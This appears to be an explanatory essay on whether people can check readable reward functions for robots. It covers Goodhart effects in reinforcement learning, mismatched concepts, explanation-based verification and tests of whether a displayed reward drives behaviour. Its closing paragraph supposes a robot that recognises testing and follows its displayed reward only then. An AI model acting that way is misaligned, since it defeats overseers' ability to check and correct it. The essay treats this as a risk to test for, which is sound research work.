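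A robot's display could use both methods by asking the owner how good an outcome would be before showing her its own number, and by marking outcomes unlike those in the feedback. The analogy is limited because the participants judged single predictions and could not edit the formula. They also had no personal stake in the apartments, whereas an owner knows her own papers well.

### Systems that are still learning

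None of these experiments had people read a reward function while a system was still learning it from them and acting on it. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a program learned people's tastes and people edited statements about those tastes, but the program only predicted choices and didn't act on what it learned.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study with a real robot arm that has learned part of its reward wrongly. Before people demonstrate the task again, the robot gives them no information, shows them what it would do, or names the feature it is unsure about. The researchers then compare the rewards it learns from each set of demonstrations. This tests whether naming an uncertain feature helps people teach, but not whether they would find an error in something the robot is confident about. Those errors may be the most dangerous in value learning.

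### Best policies that nobody foresaw

A careful reader may approve a short reward function and still be surprised by the behaviour that maximises it. Suppose a robot has an hour to tidy a desk, and its display shows a reward of 1 point per minute for sorting papers and 2 per minute for wiping. The owner accepts this because she likes both, but she values sorting at 2 and wiping at 1. If training starts from an idle robot and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the displayed reward fastest, the robot adds two minutes of wiping for every minute of sorting until the hour is full. After that, it can raise the displayed reward only by replacing sorting with wiping.

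| Stage of training | Sorting | Wiping | Displayed reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| Hour becomes full | 20 min | 40 min | 100 | 80 |
| End | 0 min | 60 min | 120 | 60 |

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why training on an imperfect reward can first help and then harm. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases in a fixed direction through it. If the directions for the imperfect and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, both rewards can rise as training moves through the interior. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is more likely when the two rewards point in less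 similar directions and when the system optimises harder.

They measure the harm by the normalised drop height:

$$\text{NDH} = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} J(\pi_\lambda) - J(\pi_1)$$

Here $J$ is the true reward, scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The policy after optimisation of strength $\lambda$ is $\pi_\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ is the maximum strength. The owner's best possible hour is worth 120, so the drop in the example is (80 − 60)/120, or about 0.17.

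Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in simulated grids, trees and random environments. In each, they generated a true reward and ten imperfect ones that were progressively less like it. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 results. Because the rewards were random, we can't infer from this figure how often rewards that people write would fail. Even without a drop, the true reward can level off far below its maximum. They also derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the drop. In the desk example, stopping when the hour is full would keep the owner's 80, although 120 was possible.

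Showing people the behaviour together with the reward can help them catch errors, but someone has to choose situations that expose the fault. An owner who watched the trained robot wipe for an hour beside a heap of unsorted papers would see the problem at once. The participants in the hunger experiment trained agents and looked at the results, yet many of their rewards still failed when the food was far from the water.

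*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method to search for such situations. With simulated designers, the situations it chose led to better rewards than random or difficult-looking ones. One useful case was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car's reward led it to crash. A designer would probably not have thought to check such an easy road.

Reviewers can also work from a checklist. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight simple checks for common errors and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars.

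A learner can also put less trust in a reward that people have approved. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the system treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In a new kind of situation, it considers other rewards that would have produced good behaviour in the old ones, and acts cautiously. If the owner approved "clear surfaces: 10" after watching the robot in the living room, her approval would be weak evidence of what she wants when the robot works in the study. This makes the errors she overlooks less harmful, but it requires a good model of which situations she had in mind when she approved the number.

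### Words and concepts that do not match

A readable reward is written in words, and the system may interpret them differently from the people who read them. This is a small problem for a program that plays Go, because the person and the program both represent the game as stones on a board. Even a person who cannot tell who is winning can pick out many positions that are obviously won, and the program can aim for one of them. A household robot starts from camera images and forms whatever internal representations help it predict them. There may be no representation that corresponds to "the papers are in order", and the nearest one might be "the edges of the sheets line up".

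John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls a general version of this the pointers problem. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, many of which they never observe directly. An AI system can act on such a value only if something in its own model corresponds to the friend's happiness, and there may be no exact match.

One possible answer is to translate between the system's concepts and ours. A system that predicts the world well must hold a lot of information about papers and friends, so people might be able to build the concepts they want from the ones it has. Another is to let people refuse to value any description they don't understand, which would push the system towards more familiar concepts. But people would refuse only when they noticed they were confused, and a description like "papers in order" would not confuse them.

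People also define the same value differently. *Democratizing Reward Design* (2024) reports such differences in two studies, with 30 participants, of a system that learned each person's definition of a value. One study was about respect and the other about ethical decisions by self-driving cars. A display that gives "respect" a weight of 5 may therefore be correct for one reader and wrong for another.

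The best protection is to test a concept on cases where its possible meanings would give different scores. The robot's owner could stack her papers neatly in the wrong order, then lay them out untidily in the right order. If the robot's score for "papers in order" is high for the neat stack and low for the untidy layout, it has learned neatness rather than order.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, built this kind of checking into the learning process. Their method, REVEALE, works as follows:

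1. The system learns a reward from a person's rankings of recorded behaviour.
2. The person names a situation and asks for an explanation of its reward there.
3. The system reports the reward and how much each feature contributed to it.
4. If she rejects the explanation, the system shows her explanations from other rewards that also fit the rankings, and she picks the one closest to what she meant.
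5. The system updates its estimate, and the process repeats until every explanation passes.

In their example, a self-driving car has learned from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, but no dog appears on its own. The recordings are consistent with a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. When the person asks about a pedestrian with a dog, the explanation gives the dog little weight. She realises that the car might not stop for a stray dog, so she rejects the explanation and chooses "pedestrians or dogs".

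She has found an error in a situation that never occurred in the data, which readable values are supposed to make possible. Mahmud and colleagues report that the method learned well-aligned rewards in five test domains, and that adding more demonstrations or rankings did not always improve the reward. But the person has to think of a revealing situation, unless another program suggests one, and each explanation covers only that situation. The method also relies on the features meaning what their names suggest. If the car's "dog" feature actually detects leads, its explanation for a dog on a lead will look right even though the car may hit a dog without one.

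### Whether the displayed function drives the system's choices

Even if the displayed reward function has no errors, the robot may act on something else, depending on how it uses the function. A planner calculates the displayed reward of each option before it acts, so a change to the display affects its next choice. A trained policy was shaped by the reward during training and may never use it again. In that case, if the owner lowers a number on the display, the robot's behavior doesn't change until someone retrains it.

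Even when a system trains on exactly the displayed reward, its behaviour depends on the training method. Booth and colleagues trained agents on a reward of −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Over 5,000 rounds of the game, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm avoided hunger for an average of 232,055 steps, while those trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 107. The difference remained statistically significant in repeat runs.

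Changing only the discount factor had similar effects. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed when trained on them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, so a reward's success with one setting barely predicted its success with the other. A person who read the reward and knew the task perfectly would still have needed the training details to predict what an agent would do.

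Several kinds of evidence could show that a displayed function drives a system's choices. The first is accurate prediction in cases where other explanations predict something different. If the robot leaves the papers in the study alone, it may value their order or it may simply avoid the study. The owner could test this by putting some papers in the kitchen. Suppose the displayed function gives the robot's actual choice a probability of 90% in each of five such cases, and the rival explanation gives it 50%. The results then favour the displayed function by $(0.9/0.5)^5$, or about 19 to 1. Watching the robot leave the study's papers alone for another hundred days would not favour either explanation, because both predict it.

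Editing the displayed function gives stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. Before changing a value, the developers write down which choices should change and which should stay the same, then compare these predictions with the results. If they are testing a trained policy, they have to retrain it before comparing, as Gaebler and colleagues did when they changed the weights of their rubric. The developers could also replace the whole displayed function with a constant. A planner that depended on it would then rate all actions equally, so a robot that kept tidying as before would have to be acting on something else.

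Developers would need to repeat these tests as the robot learns, since the display may become inaccurate. They should also run some of the tests during ordinary use, because a robot that can tell when it is being tested could follow the displayed function only then.
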